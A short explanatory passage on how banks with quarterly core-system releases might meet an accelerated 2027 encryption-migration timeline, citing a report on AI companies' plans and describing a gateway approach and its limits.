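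*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both companies now plan to make their own move in the first half of 2027, instead of "several years out". A bank that changes its core once a quarter has about two scheduled releases before the end of that period. To keep to the same schedule, it would have to find, rewrite and test the affected code in time for one of those releases, or treat the work as an emergency.

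A bank can protect its outside connections sooner by placing a gateway in front of the core. The gateway uses the new encryption methods for traffic with customers and other banks, and passes messages to the old programs in the format they accept. This gives the bank time to change the core more carefully. But the links behind the gateway still use the old encryption, which an intruder already inside the bank's network could attack.
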